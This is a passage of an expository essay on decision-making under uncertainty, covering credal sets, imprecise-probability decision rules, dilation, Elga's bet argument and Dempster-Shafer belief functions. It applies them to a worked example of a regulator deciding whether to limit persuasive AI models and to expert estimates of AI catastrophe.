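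Missing information makes research attractive, but it also makes the value of that research hard to estimate. Sunstein discusses American guidance, in force until 2023, that let agencies consider postponing a decision while they gathered data, but warned that delay and research have costs too. He doubts that agencies could usually calculate the costs and benefits of delay in such cases. An estimate of research value based on a guess at *q* is best treated as a rough guide to the research budget.

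### Ignorance as a reason for or against a limit

People on both sides of the dispute over AI treat uncertainty as support for the policy they already prefer. Some oppose government restrictions on persuasive models because nobody has shown the models to be dangerous, while others favor restrictions because nobody has shown them to be safe. A Bayesian would object that the same lack of evidence can't support opposite conclusions.

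In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of decisive proof is no excuse for refusing to regulate. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applied this idea to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The weak principle removes only one argument against acting, and doesn't show that any particular restriction does more good than harm.

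A stronger principle that forbids all uncertain risks gives no direction, because restrictions have uncertain risks too. A strict cap on persuasiveness might stop a covert campaign, but it might also deprive small charities and voters of a useful tool. Sunstein stresses that regulators should also consider the best case, since a new technology may bring benefits that nobody can yet measure.

Choosing the most familiar option also fails to settle the matter, because what is familiar changes. Ellsberg noted that caution about unknown probabilities tends to favour existing practice over innovation, sometimes even when existing practice is very risky. Existing practice is to do without a persuasive model before its release, but a year later, when millions of people use it, existing practice is to keep it and restricting it is the innovation. A regulator who followed this tendency could oppose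 the model's release one year and oppose restricting it the next, without any new evidence about harm.

Differences in the stakes can still justify a choice. A regulator might reasonably prefer a limit that can be lifted later to a harm that can't be undone, or give extra weight to losses that fall on people who never agreed to the risk. The regulator would need to state these reasons even if everyone knew the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state must justify restrictions is a view about freedom, and people can likewise accept or reject it without an opinion on *q*.

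### Consistency and accuracy

Two regulators can satisfy all of Savage's postulates and still disagree about policy. If one puts *q* at 1% and the other at 60%, the first should set no limit and the second should impose the strict cap. Neither will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and both policies are admissible. The theorems establish how a person's choices should fit together if the postulates hold, but not that either probability is well founded.

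Binmore illustrates the gap between consistency and accuracy with a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. Her bets may be perfectly consistent and reveal definite probabilities for where the ball will land, although those probabilities are wrong. He also points out that physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, which contradict each other where they overlap, because each predicts accurately in its own field. People who care about the truth sometimes put up with an inconsistency until they find a better theory.

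Consistency can still improve a judgement, because fixing a contradiction makes people reconsider their reasons. If an analyst's direct guess for *q* is 1%, but their figures for reach, persistence and social spread imply 20%, they have to revise something. The postulates don't determine which figure to change, so the analyst can only decide that from evidence about persuasion.

Savage acknowledged a related weakness. People feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and he knew of no satisfactory way to make that difference precise. His theory represents a *q* of 5% based on hundreds of comparable cases and a *q* of 5% based on a guess by the same number.

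## Using a set of probabilities instead of one

A set of probabilities can represent the difference between a well-supported estimate and a guess, which Savage's single number leaves out. An analyst with hundreds of comparable cases might put *q*, the probability of the severe scenario, between 4% and 6%, while one who is mostly guessing might put it between 0.5% and 10%. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued for this approach from 1974 onwards, and the statistician Peter Walley set out its mathematics at length in a 1991 book.

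A credal set contains all the probability distributions a person regards as compatible with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have a precise probability for everything. The person believes what all the members agree on and suspends judgement where they differ. In the regulator's example, suppose every member gives the middle scenario a probability of 0.2, but their values for *q* cover the whole range from 0.5% to 10%.

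The lower probability of an event is the lowest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. The two are related:

upper probability of X = 1 − lower probability of not-X

If the severe scenario has a probability between 0.5% and 10%, the probability that it doesn't happen is between 90% and 99.5%. Walley interpreted lower and upper probabilities as prices for bets. A regulator with this credal set would buy a ticket that pays £1 if the severe scenario happens for up to 0.5p, and would sell one for 10p or more.

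In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) distinguished two reasons for using a range of probabilities. Some people are committed to a single probability but can't say exactly what it is. Others have thought clearly about the evidence and concluded that it doesn't single out one number. Only the second group disagrees with Savage, because people in the first group should still choose as though they had one probability.

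For the second group, two policies can be impossible to rank without being equally good. If a regulator were indifferent between no limit and the staged limit, making the staged limit one unit cheaper would settle the choice. It wouldn't settle the choice if *q* could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10%, because having no limit would still cost less at the bottom of the range and the staged limit would still cost less at the top.

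### Where the set comes from

Sometimes a range follows from evidence that is precise but incomplete. Suppose an assessor has good grounds for giving a 30% probability to the effects of AI persuasion persisting and a 20% probability to their spreading, but doesn't know how the two are linked. For any two events with probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability of both lies within these limits:

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

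Here the limits are 0 and 20%. An assessor who assumed independence would get 6%, but the evidence doesn't support that assumption over the alternatives.

A range can also represent disagreement. If one expert says 0.5% and another says 10%, a group can keep both numbers instead of averaging them. Averaging can create a belief that nobody holds. Suppose two analysts both consider persistence and spread independent, but one gives each a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for both occurring are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18, or about 28%. The average probability for each one alone is 1/2, so the probability of both would be 25% if they were independent. The averaged probabilities therefore imply a link between persistence and spread that both analysts reject.

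Levi nevertheless thought that a credal set should include every weighted average of its members, because each average is a possible way to resolve the conflict. His critics point out that this brings the unwanted link back into the set.

### Updating the set

When new evidence arrives, each member of the committee updates by Bayes' rule, and the results form the new set. Take the experiment that surveys AI users' friends, with an 80% chance of an alarm if the severe scenario is true and a 10% chance otherwise. After an alarm, the probability of the severe scenario becomes:

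0.8*q* / (0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*))

After an alarm, the probability that started at 0.5% rises to about 3.9%, and the one that started at 10% rises to about 47%. The range is now wider in percentage points, but the choice is clear because the staged limit has the lowest expected loss at every probability in the range. If there is no alarm, the range falls to about 0.1% to 2.4%, and no option is best throughout it, because the staged limit still has the lowest expected loss at the very top.

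### Rules that rule policies out

A credal set gives each policy a range of expected costs. With *q* between 0.5% and 10%, the ranges are:

| Policy | Lowest expected cost | Highest expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 | 44 | *q* is below about 2.3% |
| Staged limit | 11.45 | 20 | *q* is above about 2.3% |
| Strict cap | 60 | 60 | Never in this range |

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for choosing between options with a set of probabilities. Three of the rules only eliminate options, so they may leave more than one. Here, E*ₚ*(A) is the expected cost of policy A according to committee member *p*.

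- Interval dominance rejects A if its lowest expected cost is above the highest expected cost of some other policy B: min E*ₚ*(A) > max E*ₚ*(B).
- Maximality, which Walley favoured, rejects A if every member finds the same policy B cheaper: E*ₚ*(A) > E*ₚ*(B) for all *p*.
- E-admissibility, which Levi favoured, keeps A only if at least one member finds it the cheapest of all: for some *p*, E*ₚ*(A) ≤ E*ₚ*(B) for every B.

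All three rule out the strict cap because its cost of 60 is higher than any cost in the other policies' ranges. They keep no limit and the staged limit because the ranges for these two policies overlap and each policy has the lowest cost for some members of the set.

The three rules can disagree when the list of policies is longer. Suppose we add a slightly tougher staged limit, with losses of 15, 20 and 95 in the three scenarios. Its expected loss ranges from 16.4 to 24, which overlaps with the original's range of 11.45 to 20. Interval dominance therefore keeps it, because that rule may compare one policy's expected loss at a low *q* with another's at a high *q*. But the new limit's expected loss is at least 4 units higher than the original's under every member of the set, so the other two rules reject it.

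Maximality can allow a compromise that E-admissibility rules out. A voluntary code with losses of 5, 25 and 205 would have an expected loss of 9 + 200*q*. Having no limit gives a lower expected loss than the code when *q* is below 2.5%, and the staged limit does when *q* is above about 1.8%. The code isn't the best option under any probability in the set, so it isn't E-admissible. Maximality allows it because no single alternative has a lower expected loss under every probability in the set.

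Levi argued that people should choose an option only if it is the best under at least one probability they take seriously. Walley pointed out that the two rules allow the same options if people can also choose by lottery. Levi replied that choosing by lottery is the exception, and it would certainly be unusual in lawmaking.

### Rules that pick one policy

A regulator who has to announce something needs a further rule. The best known is to choose the policy with the smallest worst expected cost over the set:

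choose A to minimise max E*ₚ*(A)

The worst expected costs are 44, 20 and 60, so this rule selects the staged limit. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule a foundation like Savage's. They assumed that a person can rank all options, and weakened the requirement that mixing two options with the same third one never changes their order, so that it applies only when the third option has a certain result. They added that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because mixing can hedge. In Ellsberg's urn, for example, a person who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow has a one in three chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

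Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who meets their conditions behaves as though they had a credal set and judged each option by its worst expected value. The choices in Ellsberg's urn that violate Savage's theory therefore meet a slightly weaker standard of consistency. Like Savage's theorem, theirs doesn't show that the probabilities are well founded.

The rule is less extreme than minimax cost, which selects the cap. The two coincide only if the credal set contains every possible probability. In this example, no policy's expected cost falls as *q* rises, so only the top of the range matters, and the rule selects the policy with the lowest expected cost there. That policy is the staged limit whenever the top of the range is between about 2.3% and 54%.

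The worst-case rule can select an option that no committee member would choose. In an example from Troffaes, the probability that a coin lands heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails, and another pays 2.35 either way. The first has a worst expected value of 2.28, so the rule ranks the second higher. The list also includes bets that pay 4 on one side and nothing on the other. At every probability in the range, some other bet has a higher expected value than the fixed 2.35. Levi's approach avoids this problem by using the worst expected value only to break ties among E-admissible options. For the regulator, his approach also leads to the staged limit. However, Levi didn't think the tie-breaker was obligatory, and other aims could decide between the E-admissible options.

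A regulator can also use a set of probabilities to test whether a policy is acceptable. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) compares regulation to checking whether a financial position is acceptable under a set of plausible stress-test scenarios. If the regulator required an expected cost of at most 25 under every probability in the set, only the staged limit would pass.

Someone who finds the worst-case rule too gloomy can apply Hurwicz's compromise to expected costs, with a weight *w* on the worst:

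score of A = *w* × max E*ₚ*(A) + (1 − *w*) × min E*ₚ*(A)

The score is 6 + 38*w* with no limit and 11.45 + 8.55*w* with the staged limit. Having no limit gives the lower score only if *w* is below about 0.19, so only a very optimistic regulator would choose it. But for these three policies, choosing *w* amounts to choosing a single value of *q*. For example, a weight of 0.5 gives the same scores as a *q* of 5.25%, the middle of the range.

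The economists Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed another approach in 2005, which economists call smooth ambiguity aversion. The person gives each member of the set a weight *m*(*p*), according to how plausible it is, and applies a curved function φ to the expected costs before averaging them:

score of A = sum of *m*(*p*) × φ(E*ₚ*(A)) over all *p*

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected cost. If φ curves upwards, high expected costs get extra weight. Suppose the regulator assigns a 90% probability to *q* being 0.5% and a 10% probability to *q* being 10%. The average expected cost is 9.8 with no limit and 12.3 with the staged limit, so a Bayesian would set no limit. If φ squares the expected costs, the scores are 226 with no limit and 158 with the staged limit, so the regulator would choose the staged limit. As φ curves more sharply, the result gets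 closer to that of the worst-case rule.

This approach uses the whole range of values for *q* instead of only its ends, and a small change in the evidence doesn't abruptly change the scores. But it requires assigning probabilities to the possible values of *q*, and someone who couldn't justify a single value may find those probabilities even harder to justify.

None of these rules, in the form given here, is cautious about the outcomes themselves. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates caution about probabilities from caution about outcomes, and points out that a person can guard against not knowing the probabilities while accepting a known risk of disaster whenever the average looks good. A regulator who was cautious in both ways might take the worst *q* in the set and compare the average loss in the worst tenth of outcomes. At a *q* of 10%, the worst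 tenth is exactly the severe scenario, so the losses are 400, 100 and 60, and the strict cap ranks best. The set of probabilities therefore rules out the strict cap only for a regulator who is willing to average over outcomes.

### Wider sets for higher stakes

The decision theorist Brian Hill proposed in 2013 that the set of probabilities a person uses should depend on how much is at stake, and the philosopher Richard Bradley developed a similar view in a 2017 book. A person can be more confident in a wide range of probabilities than in a narrow one. It is reasonable to act on the narrow range when the stakes are low, but when they are high, the person should use a range wide enough to be confident in.

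The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes an earlier version of the idea, which Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin published in 1982. They imagined three tennis matches. In the first, the players are known to be equally good. In the second, nobody has heard of either player. In the third, one player is much better, but nobody knows which. A Bayesian might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches. Gärdenfors and Sahlin instead rated how reliable each possible probability was, and used only those above a threshold that depends on the circumstances. The reliable probabilities are all close to 50% for the first match, but close to 0 or 100% for the third.

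The regulator's ranges might look like this if the worst-case rule makes the choice:

| Stakes | Range for *q* | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as a trial in one town | 1% to 2% | No limit |
| Medium | 0.5% to 10% | Staged limit |
| High, such as a permanent national law | 0.1% to 60% | Strict cap |

Dividing every loss by a thousand would not change the ranking of policies under a single probability, but it can here, because decisions with lower stakes require less confidence. This fits Ellsberg's cautious person, who would act on a best estimate only when pennies were at stake.

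Under this proposal, the regulator also has to decide how to measure the stakes and how much confidence a given level of stakes requires. Neither has an obvious unit. A company could also avoid a limit by dividing a national release into a thousand local ones. Each would count as a small decision and go ahead, although the regulator would have restricted them as a single release. When the regulator measures the stakes of one decision, it therefore has to include the other decisions it expects to make.

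### Evidence that makes a range wider

Learning the answer to a question can widen a person's range of probabilities, whatever the answer is. Statisticians call this dilation, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed it in detail in 1993. The philosopher Roger White later gave an example with a fair coin.

Suppose an analyst knows nothing about a claim, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 1. A colleague who knows whether the claim is true writes it on one side of a coin and its negation on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The colleague paints over the heads and tails designs so that nobody can tell which side is which, and tosses the coin. Before seeing the result, the analyst gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5.

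The coin lands with the claim facing up. This side is heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so the probability of heads now equals the probability of the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the other side had landed facing up, the probability of heads would have equaled the probability that the claim is false, which also ranges from 0 to 1. The analyst knew in advance that either result would replace a precise probability of heads with total uncertainty.

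White objected that the analyst learns nothing about how the coin landed from seeing the claim. He also argued that people who know what they will believe tomorrow, after learning more, should believe it today. Dilation also causes a practical problem. Suppose the analyst follows the worst-case rule and can bet on heads, winning 60p or losing 40p. The bet is worth 10p on average before the analyst sees the coin. Afterwards, its worst expected value is a loss of 40p, so the analyst refuses it. The analyst would therefore pay up to 10p to bet without looking. Free information can never make a decision worse on average for someone with a single probability.

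Defenders reply that the side facing up is relevant to whether the coin landed heads. Someone who was 90% sure of the claim would become 90% sure of heads on seeing the claim face up. Only someone who gave the claim exactly 50% could treat the result as irrelevant, and the analyst has no grounds for that number. People with different precise probabilities for the claim would also come to disagree about the coin, without any of them being unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two possible results leave the analyst with different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same in both, because heads means the claim is true after one result and false after the other.

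Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, explored whether people could avoid dilation by updating differently or by using only some kinds of set. The second approach has little room to succeed. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) noted in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that if fair coins exist, anyone who insists on avoiding dilation entirely has to give up all but trivial ranges of probability.

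In persuasion research, dilation is a problem when nobody knows whether a piece of evidence supports or undermines a claim. Suppose a regulator gives a 50% chance that covert AI campaigns are increasing and tracks how many accounts platforms remove. More removals could mean more campaigns, or better detection that is driving campaigns away. If the probability that the change in removals correctly indicates whether campaigns are increasing is between 30% and 90%, a rise in removals changes the 50% to a range of 30% to 90%, and a fall changes it to 10% to 70%. Both ranges contain the original 50%, so the evidence has only added uncertainty. If researchers first established that the indicator is right at least 60% of the time, a rise would give 60% to 90% and a fall 10% to 40%, so either result would be informative.

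### Why complete ignorance can't be corrected

Someone who knows nothing about the severe scenario might want to allow every value of *q* from 0 to 1. Evidence can then never narrow the range, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. A starting value of 0 stays at 0, and a starting value of 1 stays at 1. Every value in between also remains in the range, because some starting value updates to it.

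Leaving 0% and 100% out of the set doesn't help. Each alarm from the experiment multiplies the odds of the severe scenario by eight, so ten independent alarms multiply them by about a billion. That would raise a starting probability of one in a trillion to only about 0.1%, and the set contains far lower starting probabilities. If the starting range is instead 0.5% to 10%, three alarms raise the whole range above 70%.

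This has odd results for policy. If the regulator allowed every possible set of probabilities for the three scenarios, the worst-case rule would select the strict cap whatever the evidence, unless something ruled out the severe scenario completely. E-admissibility would allow all three policies forever.

Walley accepted that a completely open set is useless for learning, and recommended sets that are nearly open. The philosopher Susanna Rinard argued that such a set is never a legitimate state of belief at all. On either view, some starting assumption is needed, because the speed of learning depends on how close to zero the range begins. Three alarms raise a lower end of 0.1% to about 34%, but they raise a lower end of one in a million to only about 0.05%.

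In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder examines this problem for the view that a credal set should include every probability function compatible with the evidence. That view is the main motive for using sets, so its supporters can't easily exclude extreme members just because they respond slowly to new evidence. One suggestion is to drop members that gave a very low probability to what then happened. This would restore learning, but someone would have to choose the cut-off. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues that some models that use ranges of probabilities still do better overall than single probabilities, judged by how well they handle learning, coherence and irrelevant changes in how a problem is described.

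### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against credal sets concerns decisions that come one after another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagined a person called Sally who cares only about money and hears in advance that she will be offered two bets on whether it will rain:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

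Anyone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. Suppose the probability of rain is between 10% and 80%. Bet A has a positive expected value if the probability is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. The range includes probabilities above and below each of these figures, so E-admissibility allows Sally to refuse A and then refuse B. She would gain nothing, which is worse than accepting both, whatever the weather. This can't happen to someone with a single probability, because the expected values of the two bets always add up to $5, so at least one must be positive.

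Elga considered three ways out and rejected each of them.

A strict rule, such as always using the middle of the range, would prevent Sally from refusing both bets. But she would then have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If the evidence is too vague to support a probability of exactly 45%, it also seems too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

A second proposal is that people narrow their range of probabilities when they act. If Sally refused Bet A, she would commit herself to a probability of at least 60%, and would then accept Bet B. Elga objected that, by the same reasoning, a person who puts on a waterproof poncho would have to become more confident of rain, although choosing clothes is no evidence about the weather.

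The third is to judge plans or sequences of choices as a whole. Sally could then refuse Bet B if it were the only bet offered, but not if she had already refused Bet A. Elga replied that Sally's beliefs and the money at stake in Bet B are the same in both cases, and she cares about nothing else, so her earlier choice should make no difference.

In the original paper, Elga concluded that no acceptable rule exists for people with ranges of probability. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he conceded that the worst-case rule escapes this criticism if Sally thinks ahead. She can foresee that if she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, since the second bet turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If she refuses Bet A, she will refuse Bet B too and get nothing, so she accepts both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argued that Elga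 had not established his conclusion. Elga's correction does mention a drawback of the worst-case rule, which is that people who follow it will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, as the analyst with the painted coin would.

In 1999, Levi answered a similar worry of Walley's. He argued that people who expect both offers should consider them together and accept both. If they don't expect the second offer, they make no mistake by refusing the first, and if they are unsure, they can take that into account. Elga's reply to the third proposal also applies to Levi's answer, because Sally still needs a reason to keep to her plan when Bet B arrives. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defended the bolder position that a rule may permit people to refuse both bets as long as it doesn't require them to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the argument, if it worked, would also show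 that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong.

The argument gives regulators another reason not to decide on measures separately. A department could reject one proposal that is beneficial only if AI persuasion spreads and another that is beneficial only if it doesn't, even though adopting both would guarantee a gain.

### Whether the ends are better founded than a single number

An analyst who can't justify a *q* of 5% may find it no easier to justify a range of exactly 0.5% to 10%. The experiments on persuasion don't exclude 12%. Giving each end of the range its own range would repeat the problem indefinitely, because every new range would also have exact ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's practical answer is that a model should be only as detailed as its purpose requires. For example, a model of the tides must include the moon but not Venus, and a model of a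 cannonball's path can leave out both.

Some endpoints of a probability range have a better basis than others. If the probability that effects persist and the probability that they spread are both known, arithmetic gives the limits on the probability that they do both. In the invented persuasion chain, the chance of severe harm was about 1% if the factors were independent and 23% if they all moved together. These endpoints are easier to defend than two guesses because anyone can see the assumption behind each. They still depend on the invented ranges for the factors, and total dependence is not necessarily the worst case.

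The exact ends of a range often don't matter, as long as they stay on the same side of the break-even points. For example, the worst-case rule still selects the staged limit if the top of the regulator's range rises from 10% to 23%. A single estimate has the same leeway, so a range doesn't make the choice of the staged limit any safer. But a range does show when the evidence leaves more than one policy open. Reporting 0.5% to 10% keeps open the option of having no limit, which an estimate of 5% would appear to rule out.

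A range can also be wide despite plenty of evidence, as when two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other. A narrow range can come from symmetry alone, as with the painted coin before anyone looks at it. Readers of a published range therefore need to know how the assessor arrived at it.

Ranges are also harder to check than single probabilities. Under the usual scores for forecasts, people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no single-number score can reward honesty about ranges in the same strict sense. A regulator could pay forecasters for accurate probabilities, but would find it harder to design a payment that stopped them from reporting ranges that are too wide or too narrow.

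## Measuring ignorance separately with belief functions

An assessor can state how much evidence there is for a claim, how much there is against it, and how much is missing, instead of giving a range. Ngo's idea of dividing a belief between true, false and Knightian uncertainty is an informal version of this. The mathematics, called Dempster-Shafer theory, comes from a 1967 paper by the statistician Arthur Dempster and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. In the CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposed using the theory to assess catastrophes caused by AI.

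Lohn argues that probability works well for randomness, but that uncertainty about AI catastrophes is mostly ignorance. For example, AI models in one study recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but nobody knows how far human leaders would follow such advice.

### Belief and Plausibility

Imagine a six-sided die with three sides hidden. Of the three visible sides, one has a star and two are blank. Lohn describes the evidence about the next roll with three numbers that add up to 1:

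[C, N, I] = [certainty that it happens, certainty that it doesn't, ignorance]

For a star, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Two measures follow from it, written with capital letters because they have technical meanings:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

The Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. Someone who assumed the hidden sides were like the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. If no sides were hidden, all three numbers would be the same.

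For the die, Belief and Plausibility are also the lower and upper probabilities of a star. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail once an analyst combines conflicting sources.

The theory is most useful when the evidence concerns the reliability of a source. In Lohn's example, a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The Belief in his guilt is 80%, but the Belief in his innocence is zero, because an unreliable witness might still have named the right man. An investigator could treat a report of a covert AI campaign the same way. If the method behind the report works 60% of the time and is uninformative otherwise, the triplet is [0.6, 0, 0.4].

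### What an estimate of 25% could mean

Lohn applies the theory to a study in which sceptics put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a more concerned group put it at 25%. The brief connects triplets to probabilities with this formula:

probability = C / (C + N)

An estimate of 25% could then come from [0.25, 0.75, 0], which includes no ignorance, or from [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which is almost entirely ignorance. In the second case, there is hardly any evidence for a catastrophe, but the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 99.7%. Lohn points out that these would be very different messages to a policymaker.

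The two groups could even have the same Belief. The last column of this table uses a different conversion, which divides ignorance equally between the two outcomes.

| Group | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |

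With these triplets, the groups would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and about how much they don't know. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, but the groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ. The concerned group cited cases of more intelligent species wiping out others, and the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

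Lohn's formula effectively divides the ignorance in the same proportion as the evidence. That may be reasonable for a die with half its sides visible, but with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] it means extrapolating from 0.4% of the relevant information to the other 99.6%.

*On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models* (Cobb and Shenoy, 2003) considers a conversion of this type and rejects it because it disregards what the analyst assigned to ignorance. The conversion gives no answer for complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], because it would have to divide zero by zero. When there is slight evidence of a catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.01, 0, 0.99], it gives the catastrophe a probability of 100%.

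The researcher Philippe Smets developed a standard alternative, equal division, which converts [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] to 0.001 + 0.498 = 0.499, or about 50% instead of 25%. Cobb and Shenoy prefer a third method, which compares the Plausibilities of the two outcomes and also gives about 50%.

The choice of conversion therefore changes what the experts' estimates could mean. Under equal division, the triplet that Lohn matches to the sceptics' 0.1% gives about 25%, which was the concerned group's original estimate. Equal division also reduces the difference between the groups from 250-fold to twofold.

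Under equal division, someone who estimates 25% can be at most 50% ignorant, and someone who estimates 0.1% can be at most 0.2% ignorant. The groups could still share a Belief of 0.05%, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499], but the sceptics would then be almost certain that no catastrophe will happen. So Lohn is right that the groups could share a Belief, but the suggestion that an estimate of 25% might reflect almost total ignorance depends on the formula.

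Equal division isn't clearly correct either. Like equal weights on scenarios, it depends on how someone lists the possibilities. Nobody knows which conversion the experts had in mind, if any, so the only way to find out is to ask them. Lohn's advice, which doesn't depend on any formula, is that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

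### Combining two experts

Lohn also considers two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. Their combined assessment depends first on what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If those remainders represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, with a Plausibility of 1.

If the remainders represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly conflict. Multiplying their numbers gives:

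| | Second expert: catastrophe (0.20) | Second expert: none (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| First expert: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| First expert: none (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The total conflict is 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest by dividing it by 1 − 0.29. Yager's rule, which Ronald Yager proposed in 1987, adds the conflict to ignorance.

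| Rule | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Yager's | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule gives a lower figure than either expert did, because it counts each estimate below 50% as separate evidence against a catastrophe. That makes sense for someone who would have said 50% before hearing from the experts. But if both experts began at 1%, and independent evidence raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of about 81%.

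Yager's rule can treat randomness as conflict. If two experts both know that a coin is fair, each has a triplet of [0.5, 0.5, 0] for heads. Yager's rule combines these into [0.25, 0.25, 0.5], which raises the value for ignorance from 0 to 0.5 even though the experts agree.

These effects grow with the number of experts. If ten experts all had the triplet [0.15, 0.85, 0], Dempster's rule would reduce the probability of a catastrophe to about 1 in 34 million. Yager's rule, with all the conflict added to ignorance at the end, would give a Belief close to zero and a Plausibility of about 80%.

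Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is unlikely if they have read the same papers. For shared evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like averaging and would leave the ten experts at 15%. The choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules matters less when the experts admit more ignorance. If an analyst treats Lohn's two experts as only 30% reliable, the first triplet becomes [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and the second [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The combined Belief is then about 0.08 under either rule, and the Plausibility is 0.58 or 0.59.

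Some critics doubt that an analyst should combine the two fully certain experts' judgments at all. In *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Zadeh and Ralescu (2013) allow a combination only if both sources could describe the same set of cases without contradiction. If one expert counts 15 catastrophes in 100 cases and the other counts 20, they must disagree about at least five cases. In *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Wang (2013) argues that treating ordinary probabilities as a special case of Belief is inconsistent with using Dempster's rule to combine separate evidence.

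### Zadeh's two doctors

*Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) describes the best-known perverse result of Dempster's rule, which comes from a 1984 book review by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. Two doctors examine a patient. One gives a 99% probability to meningitis, the other gives 99% to concussion, and both give 1% to a brain tumour.

A tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Each gives it 0.01, so the product is 0.0001, and the other 0.9999 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so the Belief in a tumour becomes 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule leaves the Belief at 0.0001 and assigns the remaining 0.9999 to ignorance.

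One defence of this result is that it follows from the doctors' numbers. If the first doctor is right to rule out concussion completely and the second is right to rule out meningitis completely, only a tumour remains. On this view, the mistake is to take their zeros literally. If an analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable before applying Dempster's rule, the Belief in a tumour falls to about 1%, and the Beliefs in meningitis and concussion are about 47% each. But this small change in assumed reliability reverses the diagnosis, so an analyst who uses the rule on strongly conflicting experts needs to check how much the result depends on the reliability they assume.

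Lohn acknowledges that having to choose among several rules for combining evidence, some of which give strange results, is an important shortcoming. The right rule depends on how independent the sources are and why they conflict.

### Pearl's criticism and partial praise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl raised a deeper problem. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence is enough to prove a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. Sometimes people do want the probability of proof. For example, the manager of a building project might ask how likely it is that shortages will force a change of design. But someone repairing a circuit needs to know whether a component is faulty, not whether they will be able to prove it.

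Pearl shows how acting on Belief can go wrong. Mary promises to pay Paul $1,000 if Peter correctly guesses whether her sandwich is ham or turkey, and Peter guesses by tossing a fair coin. Paul has a 50% chance of winning. But while he doesn't know what is in the sandwich, neither heads nor tails proves that he will win, so his Belief in winning is zero. If he learns which filling it is, his Belief rises to 0.5, whether the answer is ham or turkey. Someone who made decisions by Belief would pay for this information, even though neither answer changes the chance of winning.

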